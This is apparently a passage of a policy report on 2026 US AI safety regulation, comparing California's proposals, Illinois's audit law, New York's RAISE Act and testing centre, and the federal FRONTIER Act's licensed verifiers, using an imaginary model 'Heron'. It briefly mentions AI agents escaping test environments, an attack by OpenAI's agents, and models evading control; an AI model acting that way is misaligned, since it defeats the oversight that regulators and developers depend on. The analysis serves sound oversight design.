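The Government Operations Agency wrote the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report appeared on 16 November, the deadline in Newsom's order, and he announced its proposals two days later.

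The agency wants the state to set baseline safety standards and to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would restore public goals and compulsory oversight, the two main parts of Hadfield and Clark's proposal that SB 813 lacks. The testing requirement would also clearly cover models before release.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a licensed IVO would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have enough access to models to assess them continuously, and give regulators its unredacted findings. Under AB 1405 and SB 813, by contrast, the state need not see an audit's findings.

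| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Designated IVO (SB 813) | Licensed IVO (November proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the auditor need this status to work? | Yes, for compliance audits from 2029 | No | Yes, for the compulsory checks |
| Does the state judge its competence? | No, it collects information about qualifications and methods | Yes, under criteria due in May 2027 | Yes, and it could revoke the licence of an IVO without enough expertise |
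| Must a developer hire one? | No | No | Yes, if it develops large frontier models |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Possibly the state |

The recommendation in the last row could matter most. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California was advised to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment would remove most of that pressure. But Duflo and colleagues argued that assignment in Gujarat needed fixed fees and back-checks to work properly, so California would have to decide who sets the auditors' pay and who repeats some of their tests.

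The agency also proposes funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If evaluators could use CalCompute, they would depend less on developers for computing power. The surcharge would do little harm where audits are compulsory, but it would discourage voluntary ones.

Other proposals would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, some of the people an embedded evaluator might most want to interview.

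Officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

Under this plan, private testers would supply evidence and the state would decide how to act on it, much as agencies do under FedRAMP. But an IVO's finding could then harm a developer far more than an embarrassing report does now, so the developer would have more reason to pressure the IVO. If California adopts the shutdown power without assigning auditors itself, it will increase the pressure on auditors while leaving developers free to choose them.

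The proposals cover only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. They don't address discrimination or harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, the experts replied that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophes would make it easier to examine other harms later. Rules on independence and access could plausibly carry over, but expertise may not, since a biologist who can test Heron for pathogen risks may know nothing about bias in hiring.

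None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and members could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, had predicted in MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", because the September laws created the infrastructure for later requirements. Congress could change the plan through the FRONTIER Act, which would license verification organisations federally and limit what states can do.

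## Illinois and New York: a required audit and a state testing centre

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. California is still considering making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to add an independent audit. New York is setting up a public testing centre instead. Illinois has no procedure for deciding who is fit to be an auditor, and New York's centre may not get access to models before release.

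### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent billions on a very capable model but had little revenue would not need an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, so a company covered in one state will usually be covered in all three.

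The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company
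- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

This is mostly a compliance audit. The developer sets its own thresholds, so Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, could be dangerous and still pass. The rule on false statements might also require the auditor to check claims about the model itself. If the developer had announced that Heron gives no meaningful help with pathogens, the auditor would need some reason to believe it. But the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the auditor could probably rely on the developer's own test results without having Heron retested.

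Section 10 does not include the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them. This is odd, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal audits also cover incident reporting.

The audit is also not a pre-release test, so the developer could release Heron in February and first meet its auditor in December. The audit and framework duties both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record under Illinois law to examine, although California already requires frameworks.

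### Access, reports and penalties

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the model.

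The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

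If these officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact it. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. California's November proposal would routinely give regulators the unredacted findings.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties over audits and frameworks. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalised for skipping the audit, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A thorough audit could cost more than that, so the first fine alone may not persuade a company to pay for one, though bad publicity and the larger fines for repeat violations might.

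The penalties also give a developer a reason to want a lenient auditor. If the auditor reports that the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can use that finding to start building a case. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act never requires it to change auditors.

### Who could do the work

From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and share the cost of running the scheme. The agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Illinois will have no such list of auditors, whereas California will register its auditors from 2029. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, registry or board to admit or discipline auditors.

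The auditor has to meet three conditions:

1. It must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
2. It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
3. Neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

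Nobody checks these conditions before the audit begins. If an auditor was plainly unqualified, the attorney general could sue the developer, arguing that it never had the audit the Act requires. A court might then examine the auditor's competence for the first time. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor.

An accounting firm meets the first condition most easily. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules don't cover dangerous capabilities, but a firm that follows them knows how to test controls, document evidence and sign an opinion. It could meet the second condition by hiring or contracting a few specialists, because the Act doesn't specify how many it needs or how long they must have worked with the firm.

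The third condition rules out an accounting firm that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it rules out a firm that earns millions from the developer for other consulting, because the Act does not define "financial interest". FedRAMP explicitly forbids its cloud assessors from selling consulting to a provider they assess.

A model-testing laboratory such as METR or SecureBio clearly has the technical expertise, but it would struggle more with the first condition because it does not usually do compliance work. On the third condition, the Act forbids a financial interest, not a research relationship. The Malackowskis therefore claim too much when they write that many laboratories have research relationships with developers and that this is "the one arrangement the statute forbids". A laboratory that had once tested Heron for a fee, or had worked with the developer unpaid,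 could probably still take the job. The Malackowskis' own assurance company might benefit from a stricter reading that excluded these laboratories.

A laboratory's earlier work could still create a conflict of interest. Suppose Heron promised an outside biology test in its framework and the laboratory carried it out. As auditor, the laboratory would have to judge whether its own test fulfilled the promise. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their earlier work, but Illinois requires only that the audit be "independent" and doesn't define the word.

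A standards body usually has no stake in any developer, so it would normally meet the third condition. The other two are harder to meet. The Malackowskis note that standards bodies supply methods and don't act as a company's auditor of record. ISO, for instance, writes standards and leaves the assessments to others. The British Standards Institution also carries out assessments, so it could probably meet the first condition, but it would still have to show that it had worked with experts on frontier risks.

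The most likely auditor is therefore an accounting firm that subcontracts to a testing laboratory, like the pairing that Homewood and colleagues proposed for demanding reviews. The Act's phrase "employing or contracting with" fits this arrangement. The ban on financial interests applies to the firm the developer retains, but for the individuals who do the work, the Act requires only that the report disclose any conflicts. Read literally, the Act would let a biologist with shares in Heron's developer work on the audit as long as the report disclosed the shares, although the firm's professional rules might well forbid it.

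Readers will also have trouble comparing audit results. The Malackowskis write that grain buyers in Chicago had to inspect every wagonload until the city's Board of Trade defined standard grades, after which a receipt meant the same thing to everyone. Illinois has set no grades for AI audits, so one auditor may write "substantially complied" where another would report a serious failure. The emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in its annual reports, but the first report is not due until January 2029, a year after the audits begin.

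### New York's law and its new centre

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and information about their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois, according to GovTech. New York does not require an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

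New York may still get frameworks that are easier to audit. City & State New York (2025) reported that the final agreement on the law required developers to describe in "detail" how they will "handle" each risk, whereas California had asked how they "approach" it. Illinois kept the word "approaches". An auditor can more easily check a detailed account of what a company will do than a description of its general approach. The difference may matter little in practice, since a company will probably publish one framework for all three states.

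The state office that will run the registration portal is very new. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The office can get technical help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Governor Kathy Hochul launched at Binghamton University on 10 November.

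*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) describes a network of more than 80 scientists who will stay at their own institutions around the state. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors. The scientists can use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private donors. The centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the State University of New York, as well as state support. That $55 million would fund the federal centre, CAISI, for five and a half years at its current budget, but in New York the money must also cover basic research and training.

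The centre was planned as a research institute. In January SUNY, the state university system, described the centre's purpose as "foundational technical research" into the safety, security and transparency of AI. By November Hochul was emphasising independent tests, and said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word".

### Can the centre test a model before release?

The centre probably has no right to see unreleased models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act won't change this for unreleased models. Engadget does not attribute this to the state or to any developer. But Spangler's (2026) report of the announcement, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, mentions no arrangement for early access to models, and the RAISE Act's main duties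 are to publish and report information, not to hand over models. Developers could still choose to give the centre access, as several have done with CAISI and UK AISI.

Without early access, the scientists could still read company documents, and they could test Heron through the public interface once it was on sale. If a model's weights are public, they could run it on Empire AI's computers and get the deepest kind of access without asking anyone's permission. They could not get that access to a closed model like Heron, even with Empire AI's computers, because they would not have its weights.

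Some of the centre's most useful work may not require the developers' newest models. Morrisett told CBS News that he wants to adapt formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, to keep AI agents from escaping their test environments. Wing wants ways to detect and prevent harm from swarms of agents. Both problems caused damage in the summer of 2026, and researchers can work on them with open models.

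The scientists could also assess whether companies' safety frameworks are good enough. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes Politico as reporting that Hochul's office hopes they will scrutinise the frameworks companies submit under the RAISE Act. They could point out that Heron's pathogen threshold was too high, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do. They also would not depend on the developer for fees. But they could not tell from the framework alone whether the developer was following it, because checking this requires internal records that only the Illinois auditor has a right to see.

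Hochul plans to spend the coming months looking for ways to strengthen the state's AI laws. Legislators could require registered developers to give the centre a version of each new model without safeguards for a fixed period before release. If access stays voluntary, the centre will have to keep developers willing to cooperate, as METR does.

The centre could help with the Illinois problem sooner, because its tasks include developing measurements and standards. Its scientists could test auditors' proficiency using open models, without any developer's permission, but Illinois would have to require auditors to pass before they could carry out the audits.

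## The FRONTIER Act: federal licences for private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. Illinois will require audits without checking who performs them. California will check its verification organisations, but hiring one will be optional for developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). News of the attack by OpenAI's agents had broken the same week. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest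 and most comprehensive federal AI regulation proposed so far, but said it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or technology companies.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by computation, revenue and spending. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

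| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
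| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO |

Illinois requires an audit only if a company had more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. A start-up that had spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would not need an audit under that rule but would need a compliance audit under the federal bill. Because a developer needs an IVO only if it meets both criteria, a company that had spent $40 billion and earned $4 billion would not need one, however dangerous its models were.

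Commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### A yearly audit and a continuing assessment

The compliance auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Most of the wording matches the Illinois law, including the undefined requirement that the auditor have "demonstrated competence". The auditor does not need a licence. But the federal auditor could question the company's staff and examine its systems, which Illinois does not expressly allow. Commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising very little. The fines are much heavier than in Illinois, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that was 30 days late hiring an auditor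 could owe up to $30 million.

The IVO assesses whether the framework is good enough. It also assesses the company's governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. This work continues all year and covers models the company uses only internally. For Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, the auditor would check that the safety committee had seen the pathogen results before signing, while the IVO would judge whether the pathogen threshold was too high.

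The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June, had combined these jobs. A licensed IVO would have done both for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Separating the jobs frees the few people who can judge frontier risks for the harder question and lets accounting firms do more of the rest. But the July bill does not expressly stop one firm from taking both jobs at the same company.

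### Could a verifier measure acceptable risk?

The IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve more help with a weapon than is publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

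To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose Heron will bring benefits worth $40 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic costing $2 trillion. Heron's benefits outweigh its risk if the chance of that pandemic is below 2% a year. If one IVO put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, Heron would pass both assessments despite the hundredfold difference. It would fail if a third IVO put the chance at 1 in 20.

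An evaluator can measure parts of this, such as how many pathogen requests get past Heron's filters and how well novices do in the laboratory with and without the model. She has no good way to measure how many people will try to start a pandemic, or how many of them have the patience and equipment to succeed. The benefits are no easier to estimate, and skill in testing for pathogen risks doesn't help in forecasting economic value. The developer would have the best data on the benefits and a strong reason to exaggerate them. The bill also doesn't specify whether to compare Heron with having no such model or with the slightly weaker one already on sale. The second comparison would make Heron's benefits look far smaller.

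Even some supporters of IVOs doubt that the measurements exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". It argues that this is a reason to pass such a law, because verifiers with access and paying customers could develop better methods.

The definition would have two problems even if everyone agreed on the numbers. It would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. If Heron's benefits doubled to $80 billion, the highest acceptable chance of a pandemic would double to 4%. The definition also doesn't clearly require cheap precautions. Suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 0.1%, preventing $18 billion a year in expected harm. Heron would pass without the filter because its $40 billion in benefits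 already exceeds the $20 billion in expected harm.

Still, a vague public standard has an advantage over the EU's code, which lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Commerce must also write minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to replace much of this arithmetic with specific limits, such as a maximum rate at which pathogen requests get past the filters.

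### Getting a licence

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with 180 days to write the licensing rules. An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan setting out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use
- how it will recommend fixes and check that the company has made them
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change
- which subcontractors it will use
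- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. No applicant could meet this condition if it were read strictly, because an IVO can advise a developer but can't ensure that the developer follows the advice. The Under Secretary would probably have to settle for a plan that was likely to reveal any serious weakness.

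A single licence covers an IVO for every kind of catastrophe, whereas NVLAP accredits a laboratory for named tests. But the Under Secretary can form expert panels on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licences, so biologists could examine an applicant's methods for assessing pathogen risks. An accounting firm could also win a licence by subcontracting the biology work to a group like SecureBio. The subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on competence, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the firm would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

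The applicant must also show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. The rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But each developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, so an IVO that did only these assessments would earn all its fees from the industry it was supposed to be independent of.

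The bill bans payments to compliance auditors that depend on the result, but it doesn't ban them for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add that rule. It also doesn't have the government assign IVOs or make companies change them periodically. The Gujarat trial suggests this omission could matter more than any of the qualifications in the plan.

### Losing a licence when a model fails

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on any of these findings:

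1. Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. It has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the industry.
4. Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has broken its other duties under the bill.

The fourth ground covers the IVO's results as well as its procedures. Fathom (2026) praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up in practice. The June draft already had this ground, but the July bill adds a defence. The IVO keeps its licence if it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and the model failed because the developer did not make them.

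Suppose an IVO warns that Heron's pathogen filters are weak and recommends a replacement that would work. If the company ignores the advice and the filters turn out to be dangerously weak, the IVO keeps its licence. If the IVO had instead recommended a replacement that also failed once installed, it would lose its licence because its advice was inadequate. It would also lose its licence if it never noticed the weakness, even if it had followed its approved plan perfectly.

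Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are strict, but this ground for revoking a licence doesn't require one. The Under Secretary could act after another team got past filters the IVO had approved, or after an escape that hurt nobody. A disaster wouldn't prove that the IVO was wrong, either. If the IVO had estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that Heron would cause a pandemic, and Heron then caused one, the IVO could argue that its estimate was correct and the world was unlucky. The Under Secretary would have to judge the estimate, which raises the measurement problem again.

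The defence gives IVOs a reason to report problems they might otherwise play down. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that whatever went wrong would already be in a report. A developer reading 80 recommendations might miss the three that mattered. Commerce could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings, and developers would have reason to avoid an IVO that reported too many trivial problems.

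Revocation would be the main threat to a careless IVO, because the bill protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a multibillion-dollar claim for an assessment fee. But the EU requires its notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and near-total immunity would give insurers no reason to check whether an IVO was doing its job.

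The threat also weakens if there are few IVOs. If one IVO assessed three of the largest developers, the Under Secretary might depend on it too heavily to revoke its licence, much as OSHA came to depend on Underwriters Laboratories.

### One assessment, day by day

An IVO must report at least every six months, or more often if it thinks the risks require it.

| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
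| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. |
| By day 14 | The company tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations. |
| By day 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough. It has seven days from the company's response. |
| By day 30 | The company files a response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. |

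Sending the report to both parties at once makes it harder for a company to soften the conclusions before the government sees them. METR and Redwood changed the tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing OpenAI's comments. But the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing a company an early draft.

The public would get less information than the government. The company must publish the report but not the IVO's later opinion, and the bill exempts material given to the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. A reader could learn on day 30 that Heron's filters were weak without learning that the IVO considered the planned repair inadequate. If officials think the company has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within another 30 days. The Under Secretary and the attorney general can see the full report on request.

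If something changes between reports, such as Heron showing a new ability, and the IVO concludes that its earlier findings no longer hold, it has seven days from that conclusion to send a supplemental report. The company then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether a company has made its repairs, or investigate an incident.

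The bill requires the company to answer the IVO's recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to follow them. Regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is unclear whether this refers to the developer's failings or the IVO's.

### When the danger is imminent

If the IVO decides that Heron's weaknesses pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict Heron's development, release or internal use. The Secretary doesn't need a referral to act, and the power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

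The process starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide the case. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

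A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the company has met its conditions or the risk has passed. An order can apply to just part of a model, so the Secretary could take away Heron's biology functions and leave the rest running. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 10 years.

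A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until the final order was issued, it could challenge a provisional order there only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. Judges would be cautious about second-guessing the Secretary in an emergency, but the delay would be very expensive for a company that earns billions from one model.

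### No release has to wait for an assessment

The bill does not require a developer to wait for an IVO's assessment, or for any government test, before releasing a model. If the IVO reported in January and Heron was ready in March, the company could release it that month and discuss it in the July report. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the NSA would normally review a covered model before release.

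Some other requirements come close to mandating outside testing before release. A large developer needs a current registration to develop, release or operate a frontier model, but to register it files details of its owners and contacts and pays a fee, and does not have to pass a test. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it is released, including its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part, but the company can do all the assessments itself.

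A developer could also bind itself to outside testing, because the bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Heron's framework promised an outside biology test before release, skipping the test would break federal law. Heron could avoid this obligation by leaving the promise out, unless Commerce made such a promise one of the minimum requirements.

An IVO could still see a model before the public did. It has a right of access to records, staff and systems, and its work covers internal use, which usually begins before release. It might find in February that Heron was not ready and send a supplemental report. The company could still release Heron, but it would have to explain its decision to the Under Secretary and perhaps later to a jury.

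### From CAISI to a new Under Secretary

Under the June draft, the director of CAISI, NIST's testing centre, would have licensed IVOs. The July bill gives that power to the Under Secretary and doesn't mention CAISI.

The sponsors' summary of the bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives no reason for the change, but congressional procedure probably explains part of it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills by subject. CAISI is part of a science agency, and the Science Committee handles science agencies. The safety rules went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both sponsors sit, as DLA Piper points out.

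The change also solves a legal problem in the draft, which would have barred governments from regulating companies on the basis of information those companies had given the centre. That restriction helps a testing centre that depends on voluntary access, but it is a strange rule for a licensing authority that has to read critical reports and refer violations to prosecutors. A separate Under Secretary can enforce the law without making developers regret showing CAISI an unreleased model.

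But the new office would start without staff or experience. The June draft let the centre pay technical experts above the usual federal scale and charge IVOs and developers for the cost of oversight. The July bill has neither provision and authorises no money for licensing. Its only fee covers the cost of registering large developers.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would not need Senate confirmation. The Secretary would also make the final decision on emergency orders and need only consult the Under Secretary. A politician could therefore overrule technical staff who recommend suspending Heron, or suspend it against their advice. If an order takes effect, Congress must receive a copy within three days, but the bill requires no notice of a decision not to act.

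### Few verifiers and long queues

With so few groups able to test frontier models, licensing could leave the largest developers competing for one or two approved IVOs. The bill partly addresses this by giving a very large developer a year to hire an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The June draft would have required companies to hire one within a year of the law passing, whether or not any existed.

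If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed in October, companies would have until October 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might not arrive until the following spring, by which time frontier AI could look very different. A Secretary who disliked the scheme could also delay it indefinitely by never filling the office or licensing nobody.

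Once the first suitable IVO has its licence, the same deadline applies to every very large developer, even if that IVO can serve only one. Unlike the EU's code, the bill makes no exception for a company that searched honestly and found nobody. Subcontracting would help, because an accounting firm could share a few specialists among several clients. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were.

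A shortage of IVOs affects quality as well as timing. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill draws on the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of specialists outside government. But competition can work only if developers have several IVOs to choose from, and even then it may reward the most lenient one. The case for licensing depends heavily on whether the Under Secretary can refuse weak applicants while the queue is long.

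### Would it protect today's leaders?

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff more easily than their challengers, so regulation often protects the companies already in a market. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, answers that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. This is convincing for the IVO requirement, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can pay for an assessment and its smaller rivals don't need one.

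A developer whose revenue passed $5 billion after the scheme started would have 90 days to hire an IVO, but the established companies might already have booked them all. The bill could let newcomers share an IVO with a competitor, but that would add to OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing fears of leaks.

Licensing could also protect the first IVOs from competition. They would know what the Under Secretary wanted and have inside experience of the few companies that needed assessing. A new applicant would have to prove its methods without that access. The bill sets no deadline for deciding applications, so the Under Secretary would have to set one in the rules to avoid repeating MET Laboratories' long wait for recognition.

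### Acting before a danger is imminent

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Suppose Heron's IVO reports in March that the company's filters will be inadequate once it adds laboratory tools in the autumn. Heron plans to replace the filters the following year, and the IVO calls that plan inadequate. The Under Secretary would know this within a month but would lack clear authority to order an earlier repair. The Foundation for American Innovation sees this limit as a strength because it keeps Commerce out of ordinary product decisions.

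The emergency power may be wider than either group assumes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the Secretary could act on a weakness that might not cause harm for years. A company would argue that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, and a court might well agree.

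A power stronger than advice but narrower than an emergency order would avoid this argument. For instance, the Under Secretary could set a repair deadline after an IVO had twice called a company's response inadequate. That would give the IVO's opinion consequences without letting a private organisation issue orders.

### What states could still require

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state could argue from the word "new" that its existing duties still apply.

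If the sponsors' reading prevailed, Illinois would lose its compulsory audit, California could not require IVOs to test models, and New York could not make developers give its new centre early access. California could probably keep registering and designating auditors, since those rules apply to auditors, not developers. Its proposed power to shut down a model might also survive, because shutdowns are not one of the three areas, though a court could find that it conflicted with federal law.

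States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. The June draft would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models, but only for three years. The July version would block fewer state laws, but it has no expiry date.

Much of the opposition dates from June and was directed at the broader version. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, among the critics of that version. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it a "generational mistake" to restrict states when Congress had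 repeatedly failed to act. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, replied that 50 different sets of rules could make America fall behind China.

States were already in dispute with the administration over the same question. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

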